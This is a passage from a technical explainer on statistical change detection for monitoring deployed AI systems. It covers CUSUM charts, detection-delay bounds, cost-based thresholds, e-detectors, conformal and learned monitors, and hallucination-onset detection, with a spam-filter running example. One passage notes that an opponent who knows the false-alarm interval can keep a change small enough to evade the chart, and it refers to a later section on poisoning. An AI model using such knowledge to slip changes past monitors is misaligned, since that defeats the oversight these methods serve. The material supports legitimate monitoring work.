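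In another of their simulations, setting k too large delayed detection. They lowered an average performance score from 0.86 to 0.83, a shift of 0.6 standard deviations. With h = 4, a CUSUM with k = 0.6 took 26.5 days to detect the fall, but one with k = 1 took 184 days. In the second case k was larger than the shift, so the sum still tended to decrease after the change and reached the threshold only through a run of unusually bad days.

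### When errors come together

All of these run lengths assume that points are independent, but points in AI logs are often correlated. For example, one spam campaign can cause hundreds of similar mistakes, and a breaking news story can prompt many related questions.

If the errors in the filter's sample always came in identical pairs but still averaged four a day, ten or more would occur on about 5% of days. The daily limit would then cause a false alarm every 20 days instead of every 134. Drawing decisions at random from the whole day's traffic reduces this problem because two messages from the same small campaign rarely both end up in the sample.

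Random sampling doesn't help if the error rate itself stays high for several days and then falls again. Bourazas reports that a CUSUM with a nominal false-alarm interval of 200 points has a real interval of only 38 if neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is −0.5, so that high points tend to follow low ones, the interval rises to 743 and the chart becomes slow to detect real changes.

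The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each point from earlier ones, then chart the residuals (the differences between predictions and results). This restores the intended interval between false alarms if the model is right, but it also weakens the signal. If successive points have a correlation of 0.5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the original data becomes a shift of only about 0.58 standard deviations in the residuals. A flexible model may also learn to predict a slow drift, which would remove the change the operator wants to find.

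### When the baseline is an estimate

The calculations also assume that the operator knows the true baseline. An estimate from 5,000 labelled decisions, or 25 days of work, has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, which is large compared with the half-point rise the operator wants to detect. If the true rate is 2% but the operator estimates 1.8% and designs a CUSUM to detect a rise to 2.3%, false alarms will come roughly every 50 days instead of every 130. An estimate that is too high makes false alarms rarer but delays detection.

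Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, measured the effect of estimating the baseline for a CUSUM chart designed to run 100 points between false alarms. Only about half of the charts with estimated baselines reached 100 points. When the baseline came from 50 past observations, more than 20% of the charts had a false-alarm interval below 50 points.

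They resample the past data many times, calculate how far off the threshold would be each time, and raise it enough to protect against most of those errors. In their simulations, this achieved the intended interval in 90% of cases and delayed detection only slightly.

A self-starting CUSUM re-estimates the average and standard deviation with every new point. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, argue that this completely solves the estimation problem for normal data, provided the operator collects a fresh set of starting observations after every alarm. But a self-starting chart is a poor choice for detecting slow drift, because its baseline follows the drift. An operator worried about slow drift should probably keep a fixed baseline and use Gandy and Kvaløy's adjustment.

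Some AI systems may have no stable period from which to estimate a baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes long conversations in which a language model's performance began to decline at the first turn. When the researchers removed this background decline and introduced drift deliberately, CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. The samples are small, but the results suggest that operators should set thresholds separately for each model.

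An operator can use a target, such as a maximum error rate of 2%, as the baseline instead of estimating one. An alarm then means that the system is missing its target, not necessarily that it has changed.

### When the spread changes

Finally, the charts assume that the amount of ordinary variation stays the same. For a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a false-alarm interval of 200 points, Bourazas calculates that doubling the standard deviation triggers an alarm after about 15 points on average, even if the mean hasn't moved.

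In AI monitoring, the noise in the daily error rate can easily vary with the number of labels. If reviewers label 200 decisions on weekdays but only 50 at weekends, the rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point on weekdays and two at weekends. The log-likelihood form of CUSUM accounts for this because it scores each decision separately, so a day with fewer labels adds less evidence. Correcting for changes in how difficult the decisions are requires a risk-adjusted CUSUM.

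For other measurements, such as response length or a quality score, operators can run a second chart on the size of the deviations from the baseline, ignoring direction. In the textbook chapter, a CUSUM of this kind takes 34 points on average to detect a 32% increase in the standard deviation, while a Shewhart chart with the same false-alarm interval takes 158. A change in the mean can also set off this second chart, so operators need to read both charts together.

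## How long must detection take, and what do fewer false alarms cost?

A detection time means little without its false-alarm interval. In the filter example, with 200 labels a day and one false alarm every 500 days, the best possible chart takes about 27 days on average to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.5%. Reducing false alarms adds surprisingly little to the detection time, but smaller or slower changes take much longer to detect.

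### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, gave the problem its standard form. Let T be the item at which a rule raises its alarm and ν the last item before the change. The rule must run for at least γ items on average when nothing changes. Among the rules that meet this condition, the best one has the smallest value of

worst case over ν and over all possible histories X₁, …, X_ν of E[T − ν | X₁, …, X_ν]

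This is the average delay when the change comes at the worst moment for detection. For a CUSUM, that moment is when the sum is zero, because any evidence already in the sum shortens the delay.

Lorden found that when γ is very large, the smallest achievable delay is

delay ≈ log γ / D

where log is the natural logarithm and D is the information per item, the average log-likelihood ratio gained per item after the change (formally the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For the filter at an error rate of 2.5%, the scores worked out earlier give D = 0.025 × 0.22314 − 0.975 × 0.005115, or about 0.00059.

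*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, sets out the proof. It starts with a test that adds up log-likelihood ratios from one item onward and raises an alarm if the total ever reaches log γ. When nothing has changed, the probability of an alarm is at most 1/γ. Lorden proved that if a new test starts at every item and monitoring stops at the first alarm from any of them, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ. After a real change, the test that started at that point gains D per item on average, so it reaches log γ after about log γ / D items. Running all these tests together is the same as running one CUSUM with a threshold of log γ.

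No rule can do much better when γ is large. A rule that usually stopped on weaker evidence would break the false-alarm limit, because evidence that weak turns up by chance too often when nothing has changed.

Lorden's result left open whether another rule could beat the CUSUM at a finite value of γ. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ, provided its threshold makes the interval between false alarms exactly γ. The proof assumes independent items and known error rates before and after the change, so it doesn't cover the correlated errors and estimated baselines of the previous section.

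### Why the simple formula misleads for small changes

With γ = 100,000 items, log γ is 11.5, and Lorden's formula gives a delay of 19,500 items, or 97 days, which is more than three times too long.

Exact formulas exist for Brownian motion, a continuous random path that closely resembles a sum of many small scores. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give them in a form equivalent to

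γ = (e^h − h − 1)/D
delay = (e^−h + h − 1)/D

where h is the CUSUM's threshold in units of log-likelihood ratio. The operator solves the first equation for h and puts the answer into the second. For the filter, γD is 59, which gives h = 4.16 and a delay of 5,400 items, or 27 days.

The two formulas differ so much because the sum tends to fall before a change and reaches h only through a rare run of bad luck. Such runs become exponentially rarer as h increases. After a change, the sum rises by D per item, so the delay grows only in proportion to h.

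A threshold of log γ is therefore much higher than necessary. It does guarantee an interval of at least γ, as Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, state, but for the filter the real interval would be about 169 million items, or 2,300 years. Lorden's argument allows for a separate chance of a false alarm at each of the 100,000 starting items. But tests that start on neighbouring items share nearly all their data, so they rise and fall together. The sum needs roughly 1/D items, or 1,700, to change much, so 100,000 items contain only about γD = 59 separate chances. When γD is large, a better approximation is

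delay ≈ [log(γD) − 1]/D

The table compares Lorden's formula with the exact one for several increases, all with a false alarm every 500 days. Each row assumes a chart designed for that increase.

| Error rate rises from 2% to | D | γD | log γ / D | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 0.000025 | 2.5 | 2,293 days | 166 days |
| 2.25% | 0.00015 | 15 | 375 days | 66 days |
| 2.5% | 0.00059 | 59 | 97 days | 27 days |
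| 3% | 0.0022 | 222 | 26 days | 10 days |
| 4% | 0.0079 | 793 | 7.3 days | 3.6 days |

The simple formula is wrong by a factor of two for the largest increase and a factor of 14 for the smallest. Its answer in the first row is impossible, because the chart would raise an alarm after 500 days on average even if the system had not changed.

Ramtin and colleagues show that as γD approaches zero, the delay approaches γ, so a real change triggers an alarm no sooner than chance would. The chart loses most of its value before that point. At γD = 1 the delay is 0.46γ, only slightly shorter than the average of about 0.5γ for an operator who ignores the chart and orders a full investigation every γ items. An opponent who knows γ can deliberately keep a change this small, a problem for the later section on poisoning.

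Real scores move in jumps, so the Brownian formulas are approximations for a filter. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) study the item-by-item case in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. They replace D in the first formula with the average score lost per item before the change, which is 0.00055 for the filter. The delay is then 5,260 items instead of 5,400 for a rise to 2.5%, and 690 instead of 720 for a rise to 4%.

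The formulas also agree with results from the previous section. For the daily chart with a false alarm every 130 days, they give the same 17-day delay. They also work for larger shifts. Either half of JMP's two-sided CUSUM, run alone, would give a false alarm about every 930 points. At that rate, for a shift of one standard deviation, where D is 0.5, the formulas predict a delay of 10.3 points, compared with about 10 in JMP's table.

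The value of h is less reliable than the delay, because a real sum jumps past its threshold instead of touching it. A filter chart with h = 4.16 would therefore give false alarms less often than every 500 days. Operators usually find the right threshold by simulation. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) notes that with yes-or-no data the sum can take only certain values, so the operator generally can't hit a target interval between false alarms exactly. The paper aimed for 500 items and used the shortest achievable interval above that.

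Lorden's criterion also slightly overstates the typical delay. If the change comes at a random time, the sum will usually be a little above zero already, which shortens the 27-day delay by about four days.

### The price of fewer false alarms

The next table keeps the rise to 2.5% and changes only the false-alarm interval.

| Average time between false alarms | Average detection delay |
|---|---|
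| 50 days | 11 days |
| 130 days | 17 days |
| 500 days | 27 days |
| 1,000 days | 32 days |
| 5,000 days | 46 days |

Reducing false alarms by a factor of 100 makes detection about four times slower. According to the exact formulas, increasing γ by one item adds e^−h items to the delay. At h = 4.16, an extra day between false alarms delays detection by another 22 minutes.

With an average of 500 days between false alarms, the chance of at least one in a year is about 52%. The software guide *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) sets the threshold by this probability rather than by the average interval. In its example, a hospital performs one operation a day and wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. Applying the same 5% limit to the filter requires an average of about 7,100 days between false alarms and raises the detection delay from 27 days to 49.

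An operator can also set the required detection delay first and then minimise false alarms, as Mei (2006) does in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*. This suits an operator who has promised to find problems within a certain time. To detect the rise to 2.5% in two weeks on average, the filter's operator would have to accept a false alarm every 81 days. A one-week target would mean one every 21 days, and staff might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

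### When the error rate climbs slowly

The analysis so far assumes that the error rate jumps to a new level and stays there. If it rises steadily instead, each item carries more information than the one before. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends Lorden's result to changes of this kind. It shows that, for large γ, the best delay is the time it takes for the total expected information since the change to reach log γ.

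Suppose each measurement has a standard deviation of σ and the average rises by s per item. After i items the average has moved by s·i, and the next item carries information of about (s·i)²/(2σ²). Adding this up over t items gives

s²t³/(6σ²) = log γ

and so

t ≈ (6σ² log γ / s²)^(1/3)

A slower ramp looks milder when the operator detects it but has done more total harm by then. If the ramp is eight times slower, s² is 64 times smaller and t is four times longer. At detection, the error rate has risen by s·t, which is half as much as with the faster ramp. The cumulative harm, which is the area under the ramp (s·t²/2), is twice as large.

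For the filter, σ² is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Suppose it makes 20,000 decisions a day, of which reviewers label 200. If the error rate rises by half a percentage point every 12.5 days, the formula gives a detection time of 35 days, by which point the error rate is 3.4% and the filter has made about 4,900 extra mistakes. If each half-point rise takes 100 days instead, detection takes 139 days, by which point the error rate is 2.7% and the filter has made 9,700 extra mistakes.

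These delays are overestimates, as before, because the formula uses log γ where a lower threshold would do. The ordinary CUSUM designed for a rise to 2.5% shows roughly how large the overestimate is. On the slower ramp, its sum begins to climb on day 48, when the error rate passes 2.24%. At the average rate of increase, the sum takes another 60 days to reach 4.16, for a total of about 108 days. Chance variation would probably shorten this slightly.

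The formula fails completely for an even slower ramp. If the climb is eight times slower again, at half a point in 800 days, the predicted delay is 558 days, which is longer than the false-alarm interval. The first alarm on such a ramp would be little different from a false one. R Documentation's *xDewma.arl {spc}* reproduces a 1991 calculation by Gan for three EWMA charts, each with a false-alarm interval of 500 points. When the average rose by 0.0001 standard deviations per point, the charts took 482, 460 and 424 points to signal. By then the average had moved by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. To catch a ramp this slow from the same data, an operator has to compare the system with a fixed baseline over a much longer period and accept a long delay.

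Reducing false alarms adds even less delay for a ramp than for a jump. The predicted delay t grows with the cube root of log γ, so increasing γ from 100,000 to 1,000,000 items lengthens it by only 6%. If the change grows exponentially, as infections do early in an epidemic, Liang and colleagues find that the delay depends only on the logarithm of log γ.

Their method needs more computation than an ordinary CUSUM. On a ramp, the score for today's item depends on when the ramp began, so a single running sum isn't enough. The operator has to keep a window of recent items, at least as long as the expected delay, and recalculate the score for every possible starting date in it. For the 139-day ramp, the window would hold about 28,000 yes-or-no results, which a computer can process easily.

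A change can also fade. Liang and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the information each item gives about the change shrinks slowly, but not if it shrinks as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of items since the change. A fault that mostly corrects itself could therefore leave too little evidence for any chart to detect it reliably.

### Choosing the interval by cost

Many operators choose γ by convention, but they can calculate it from costs. Factory engineers have done so since 1956, when Acheson Duncan published the first cost model for a control chart. Charts designed this way are meant to minimise the expected cost per hour, according to *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024), which applies a later cost model to the CUSUM.

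A simple version needs three quantities. Let C be the cost of investigating a false alarm, λ the average number of changes per item, and L the harm per item while a change goes undetected. If changes are rare, the average cost per item is about

C/γ + λL·[log(γD) − 1]/D

The first term falls as γ increases and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives −C/γ² + λL/(γD) = 0, and so the cheapest interval is

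γ* = C·D/(λL)

The interval between false alarms should be longer when false alarms are disruptive and shorter when changes are frequent or harmful. It should also be longer when each item carries more information, because lengthening it then delays detection less.

For example, suppose each mistake by the filter does $1 of harm. A rise of half a point causes 100 extra mistakes a day, so L is $100 a day, or $0.50 for each labelled item. If such a change happens once every 500 days and a false alarm costs $1,000 to investigate, then

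γ* = 1,000 × 0.00059 / (0.00001 × 0.50) ≈ 118,000 items

or about 590 days. The operator would lose about $1.70 a day to false alarms and $5.60 a day to late detection.

These costs are invented, and a real operator would know them only roughly, but the result isn't very sensitive to them. An interval half as long as the best one raises the total cost by about 9%, and one twice as long raises it by about 4%. Large errors matter more, particularly when the interval is too short. An interval ten times too short multiplies the total cost by 2.6.

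The formula assumes that γ*D is well above 1. If γ*D is near 1 or lower, the chart adds little, and regular full investigations would work about as well.

*Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations* (2015) shows the same trade-off in simulated outbreaks. When a false alarm was penalized 10 times as heavily as one period of delay, the best strategy announced an outbreak after 6.8 periods on average, and 21% of its announcements were premature. When the penalty was 30 times as heavy, the average rose to 9.6 periods and the premature share fell to 5%. The paper notes that decision-makers often choose an acceptable false-alarm probability first and work backwards to the penalty. The filter's operator can do the same with the interval, since 500 days makes sense if a false alarm costs about $850, given the other figures above.

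Much of the difficulty is deciding whose losses to count. The operator pays for every false alarm, but users bear most of the harm from wrongly blocked messages. If the operator counts only a tenth of that harm, its optimal interval between false alarms becomes ten times longer, and the detection delay rises from 28 days to 47. Users would then suffer about 1,900 more mistakes per change. A regulator could correct this by setting a maximum detection delay for a change of a stated size and letting the operator find the cheapest way to meet it.

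### What more labels buy

More labels per day shorten the delay, though not quite in proportion. Keeping false alarms 500 days apart then requires a larger γ, which is measured in items, and this raises the threshold slightly.

| Labels per day | Delay in detecting a rise to 2.5% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 67 days |
| 200 | 27 days |
| 400 | 16 days |
| 1,000 | 8 days |
| 2,000 | 4.6 days |

Whether extra labels are worth paying for depends on how much harm each mistake does. In the cost example, going from 200 labels a day to 400 saves almost 11 days per change, or about $1,070 every 500 days. That is a saving of about one cent per extra label, far less than a human reviewer would cost. If each mistake did $100 of harm instead of $1, an extra label would be worth about a dollar.

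Making labels more accurate can shorten detection as much as adding more of them. The example so far assumes that reviewers are always right. If they misjudge 2% of decisions at random, in both directions, the measured error rate rises only from 3.9% to 4.4% when the filter gets worse, and each label provides half as much information. The detection delay grows from 27 days to 43, and the operator would need 400 labels a day to bring it back to 27. More labels don't help if reviewers make the same mistakes as the filter, because those errors never appear in the data.

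Detection time also depends on which items the operator labels. Suppose the filter reports its confidence, and the least confident tenth of its decisions contains half of its errors. If all error rates rise by a quarter, the rate in that tenth rises from 10% to 12.5%. Each label from this tenth provides 5.5 times as much information as a label from the whole traffic, so 200 labels a day would detect the change in about 7 days. But labelling only this tenth would miss a change that made the filter confidently wrong, so the operator should reserve some labels for a random sample of all traffic. A random sample can still be slow to show harm to a small group, because it contains only a few items from that group.

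Labeling more cases doesn't make slow outcomes arrive sooner. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) compared charts for monitoring hospitals and found that a CUSUM on yes-or-no outcomes ran a year behind charts that updated continuously, because it waited a year to classify each patient's result. The continuous charts counted each failure when it happened. A lender could similarly record missed payments as they occur instead of waiting to see whether a loan is repaid in full. If nothing informative happens before the final outcome, the whole wait adds to the detection delay, however many cases the operator follows.

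## How can a change be detected when its form is unknown?

The delays in the previous section assume that the operator knows the error rate both before and after the change. Nobody knows the later rate in advance, and an operator who monitors text or images may not know what to count. Several methods need less prior knowledge, and most of them treat monitoring as a series of bets. For a simple error rate, the best of them add only days or weeks to the delay. For text and images, the delay depends mainly on how well the monitor identifies what has changed.

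### Why testing every day causes false alarms

Suppose the filter's operator tests every evening, at the 5% level, whether the error rate is still 2%, using all the labels collected since launch. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. But the operator acts on the first rejection, so every new test adds another chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is about 19% after 10 evenings and about 37% after 100. If the tests continue indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

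In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this problem with 1,000 streams of yes-or-no results. They recalculated a standard 90% confidence bound as data arrived, and the bound had soon failed at least once in more than 10% of the streams.

The operator could make each test stricter than the last. If the i-th test has a level of 5% × 6/(π²i²), the levels never add up to more than 5%. The first test has a level of 3% and the tenth 0.03%. But consecutive tests share nearly all their data, so this correction is much stricter than it needs to be and slows detection.

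### A bet that the system has changed

A hypothetical bookmaker believes that the filter's error rate is 2% and offers fair odds on each labelled decision. A $1 stake on "error" returns $50 if the decision is wrong and nothing if it is right. A gambler who suspects that the filter has got worse starts with $1 and stakes 0.51% of their current wealth on "error" for every decision. Each error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.25, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.9949.

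These are the likelihood ratios for 2.5% against 2%, so the gambler's wealth is the evidence from earlier sections in another form. A gambler who expected a larger rise would stake more. Whatever the stake f, the average multiplier at a 2% error rate is

0.02(1 + 49f) + 0.98(1 − f) = 1

so no strategy makes money on average unless the error rate is above 2%. The gambler may even change the stake after every result, provided the stake is fixed before the next label arrives.

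The gambler's wealth is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one chooses to stop, if nothing has changed. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, follows from this:

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If the gambler stops on reaching $c, the expected wealth is at least $c times the probability of getting there. The expected wealth can't exceed $1, so that probability is at most 1/c. An operator who raises an alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone looks.

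The table plays the game on the ten invented days from the CUSUM example.

| Day | Errors in 200 | Day's multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.90 | $0.90 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.41 | $1.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.71 | $0.90 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.57 | $0.51 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.13 | $0.58 |
| 6 | 7 | 1.78 | $1.03 |
| 7 | 6 | 1.41 | $1.45 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.90 | $1.30 |
| 9 | 8 | 2.23 | $2.90 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.23 | $6.47 |

The CUSUM raised an alarm on day 10, but the gambler has $6.47, still well short of $20. If the filter hadn't changed, the chance of ever reaching $6.47 would be at most 15%. The CUSUM was quicker partly because its threshold allowed a false alarm every 130 days.

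### A lifetime limit or an average interval

Ville's inequality gives a lifetime limit, a cap on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The charts in earlier sections instead control the false-alarm interval, the average wait for a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that no rule can offer both a lifetime limit below 100% and a finite interval. If the limit is 5%, for example, at least 95% of unchanged systems never trigger an alarm, which makes the interval infinite. A rule with a finite interval will therefore eventually raise a false alarm on every unchanged system.

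A lifetime limit suits an alarm with drastic consequences, such as withdrawing a product. But a single betting game is slow to detect a change that comes late. While the filter works properly, the gambler loses about 10% of current wealth on a typical day, and after 500 days has about 10⁻²⁴ dollars left. If the error rate then rises to 2.5%, the gambler needs about 490 more days to reach $20, compared with 25 days if the rise had come on the first day.

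### E-detectors: a new game for every item

The CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting at zero. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, do something similar for any e-process. A new gambler with $1 joins at every item, and the operator tracks the total wealth, M, of all the gamblers:

M(new) = (1 + M) × multiplier

When the multipliers are likelihood ratios, this is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. The operator raises an alarm when the gamblers' total, M, reaches γ dollars. The gamblers bring in $1 per item and, if nothing has changed, can't expect to hold more than they brought in. The average wait before a false alarm is therefore at least γ items, so operators can choose γ without the simulations they would otherwise need.

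An operator could also track only the richest gambler, which gives a CUSUM. A threshold of γ is still safe but, as the previous section showed, much higher than necessary. By the approximation used there, a CUSUM with this threshold takes 89 days to detect the rise to 2.5% when false alarms are limited to one every 500 days on average. Tracking total wealth takes 30 days. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend using the total when the operator doesn't know enough about normal behaviour to calculate a lower CUSUM threshold.

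The guarantee also needs weaker assumptions than the classical charts do. The filter's error rate may vary from item to item and depend on earlier results, as long as the chance of an error, given everything so far, never exceeds 2%. When scores aren't yes-or-no, knowing an upper and lower limit on them can be enough. Shin and colleagues applied the method to a basketball team's winning and losing margins, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season.

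A rule with a long average interval between false alarms may still often raise one in its first week, if it runs for a very long time otherwise. E-detectors also limit the chance of a false alarm within the first m items to at most m/γ. The filter's operator can use this bound to get close to a lifetime limit. To keep the chance of any false alarm in ten years below 5%, the operator would set γ at 14.6 million items, and detection would take 72 days instead of 30.

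### When the size of the change is unknown

All the gamblers described above bet on a rise to 2.5%. An operator who doesn't know how large the rise will be can divide each new dollar among several gamblers who expect different rises. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the guarantee still holds. With five equal shares, the gamblers whose bets best fit the actual rise have to multiply their stakes by five times as much before the average reaches γ. Because wealth grows exponentially after a change, this adds at most 13 days for the rise to 2.5%.

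Shin and colleagues prove a general bound on the extra evidence needed to cover a range of possible changes. For the filter, covering every rise to a rate between 2.25% and 4% increases the evidence required from log γ = 11.5 to at most 16.7. The table compares the options for a rise from 2% to 2.5%, with 200 labels a day.

| Method | Limit on false alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM designed for 2.5%, calculated threshold | One every 500 days | 27 days |
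| E-detector designed for 2.5%, total wealth | At most one every 500 days | 30 days |
| Five e-detectors for different rises | At most one every 500 days | At most 43 days |
| CUSUM designed for 4%, calculated threshold | One every 500 days | 45 days |
| E-detector designed for 2.5%, total wealth | At most 5% chance in ten years | 72 days |
| E-detector designed for 2.5%, richest gambler | At most one every 500 days | 89 days |
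| One betting game, change after 500 days | At most 5% chance ever | 490 days |

For a single error rate, not knowing the size of the change delays detection only slightly, and the operator may not need the mixture. A CUSUM designed for 2.5% detects a rise to 4% in about 5 days, compared with 3.6 days for one designed for 4%, so an operator can reasonably design an ordinary CUSUM for the smallest rise that matters. The stronger reason to use e-detectors is that their guarantee doesn't depend on an exact model of normal behaviour.

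### Comparing each item with earlier ones

Sometimes the operator can't describe normal behaviour. For example, the messages that reach a filter don't follow any known probability distribution. Conformal methods avoid this problem by using ranks.

The operator chooses a score for how strange an item is, such as its distance from typical messages or the gap between a prediction and the correct answer. The conformal p-value of a new item is the share of items so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If every ordering of the items is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability, the new item is equally likely to have any rank. The p-values are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the messages look like.

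A gambler can bet against this. In one simple game, betting on strange items multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 gives 0.6. The wealth is a conformal test martingale, a fair game built from conformal p-values, and Ville's inequality applies to it.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay of older conformal detectors can grow in proportion to the time before the change (T) when they have a lifetime limit, or to √γ when they control the false-alarm interval. The new versions restart the betting at every item and learn the score from the data. As T or γ becomes very large, their delays approach log T/D and log γ/D, the best possible. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and a fixed score, restarting made detection up to about 350 times faster. But these results are for very long runs, and the simulated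 shift was large, so, as with Lorden's formula, they may be a poor guide to the delay for a small change.

Slow drift causes the same problem here as it does for the self-starting CUSUM, because changed items join the comparison group and gradually stop looking strange. If the change comes after 1,000 items, then after another 1,000, half of the group consists of changed items. Comparing new items with a fixed set from a trusted period should reduce this problem.

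Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for chatbots. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and that tools create feedback loops. A conformal alarm may therefore reflect ordinary changes in how people use the system.

### Ignoring harmless changes

A change in the data doesn't necessarily make a system worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the error rate, or another measure of loss, has risen by more than a tolerated amount. They calculate an upper confidence bound for the original error rate from a labelled sample, and a lower bound for the current one that stays valid however often the operator checks it. The operator raises an alarm when

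lower bound now > upper bound originally + tolerance

One experiment tested a classifier of handwritten digits on several kinds of distorted image, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently caused an alarm, although a person would probably find this distortion the easiest to ignore. It would be hard to predict from the images alone which changes do harm.

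The test needs labels, and it can miss small rises in the error rate if the original sample is small. If the filter made 20 errors in its first 1,000 labelled decisions, the upper bound on its original error rate is about 3.1%, so a rise to 2.5% would go undetected even with no tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.25 percentage points, the operator would need well over 12,000 original labels to detect that rise.

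The test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so, like a CUSUM without the reset, it is slow to detect drift that starts late. Suppose the filter gets 2% of decisions wrong for 500 days and 4% after that. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the average takes another 500 days just to reach the 3% limit. Starting a new test at every item solves this problem but replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with a false-alarm interval. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes a different way to restart the test and shows that the detection delay falls as the harm grows. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses estimated errors when labels are missing and adjusts the threshold to control false alarms.

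*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to past items that resemble the current inputs, so that a mild covariate shift, such as more mail in Portuguese, doesn't look strange. A second game, based only on the inputs, determines when this adjustment starts. Together, the results of the two games suggest what caused a change.

| Inputs-only game | Weighted game | Likely cause |
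|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | A mild change in inputs |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Inputs too different from the original data |
| No change detected | Alarm | Concept drift |

In a test on medical spending data, researchers changed the mix of patients after 500 records. The model's prediction ranges still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended, but the ordinary conformal method raised an alarm. The weighted conformal method didn't.

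The WATCH paper also compared detection delays for concept drift on three datasets. With the lifetime chance of a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH took 116 to 190 items on average, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537 to 803. Much of this advantage disappeared when both methods were set to a false-alarm interval of 20,000 items. WATCH then averaged 102, 156 and 143 items on the three datasets, and the fastest version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test averaged 111, 154 and 193.

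WATCH needs labels to detect concept drift, and its false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their general theorem, which had omitted a necessary condition on how the data depend on the past. The condition holds in the setting they tested, so the correction does not affect their experiments.

### Learning what to bet on

All of these methods work better if someone chooses a good score in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns its own score as data arrive. Before each new item, the monitor estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to distinguish items before that date from items after it. It then bets that the classifier will score the next item higher than the average for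 30 items from before monitoring began. If the new item scores 0.9 and the average is 0.4, the monitor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.25. An e-detector adds up the winnings.

The game is only approximately fair, because an average over 30 calibration items is only an estimate. The researchers prove that the false-alarm guarantee holds as the calibration set becomes very large. In simulations, 30 items were enough, but 10 were too few for an interval of 10,000 items. The same error affects every bet, so a longer interval probably needs a larger set.

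They tried classifiers that use embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image) and others that use yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. They compared these with monitors that had a fixed score, on three kinds of data:

- In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The language-model version was fastest and soon asked whether reviews mentioned "ambiance or atmosphere". It was only slightly slower than a monitor that knew the true difference in advance.
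- In bird photographs, yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% in one test, and white crowns from 30% to 95% in another. A combination of embeddings and questions was fastest.
- In clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at a San Francisco hospital system, the change was a real software update. Embeddings, alone or in the combination, worked best because the update altered the whole structure of the notes.

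A fixed monitor based on a written description of the ambiance change did surprisingly badly, so even an operator who correctly predicts a change may choose a poor score for detecting it.

The language-model version is slower to detect broad changes, but staff can read its questions. In the hospital data, the questions showed that doctors were deleting less unnecessary text after the update. Doctors also said the notes had improved, so this alarm signalled an improvement. A median run of 250 notes cost $13.59 in language-model fees, about five cents a note.

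Zhou and colleagues tested only abrupt changes, most of them large, with at most 100 items before the change and 300 after it. A slow drift would give the classifier less contrast to learn from. Their false-alarm intervals were also only hundreds of items, far shorter than the 100,000 in the filter example. The language model must also stay the same, because an unannounced update to it could set off the alarm.

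### Detecting the start of a hallucination

An operator with labelled examples of the failure can learn the score before monitoring starts. Itkin (2026) does this in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* to detect the point in a single answer where a language model begins to make things up. The delay is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) between that point and the alarm.

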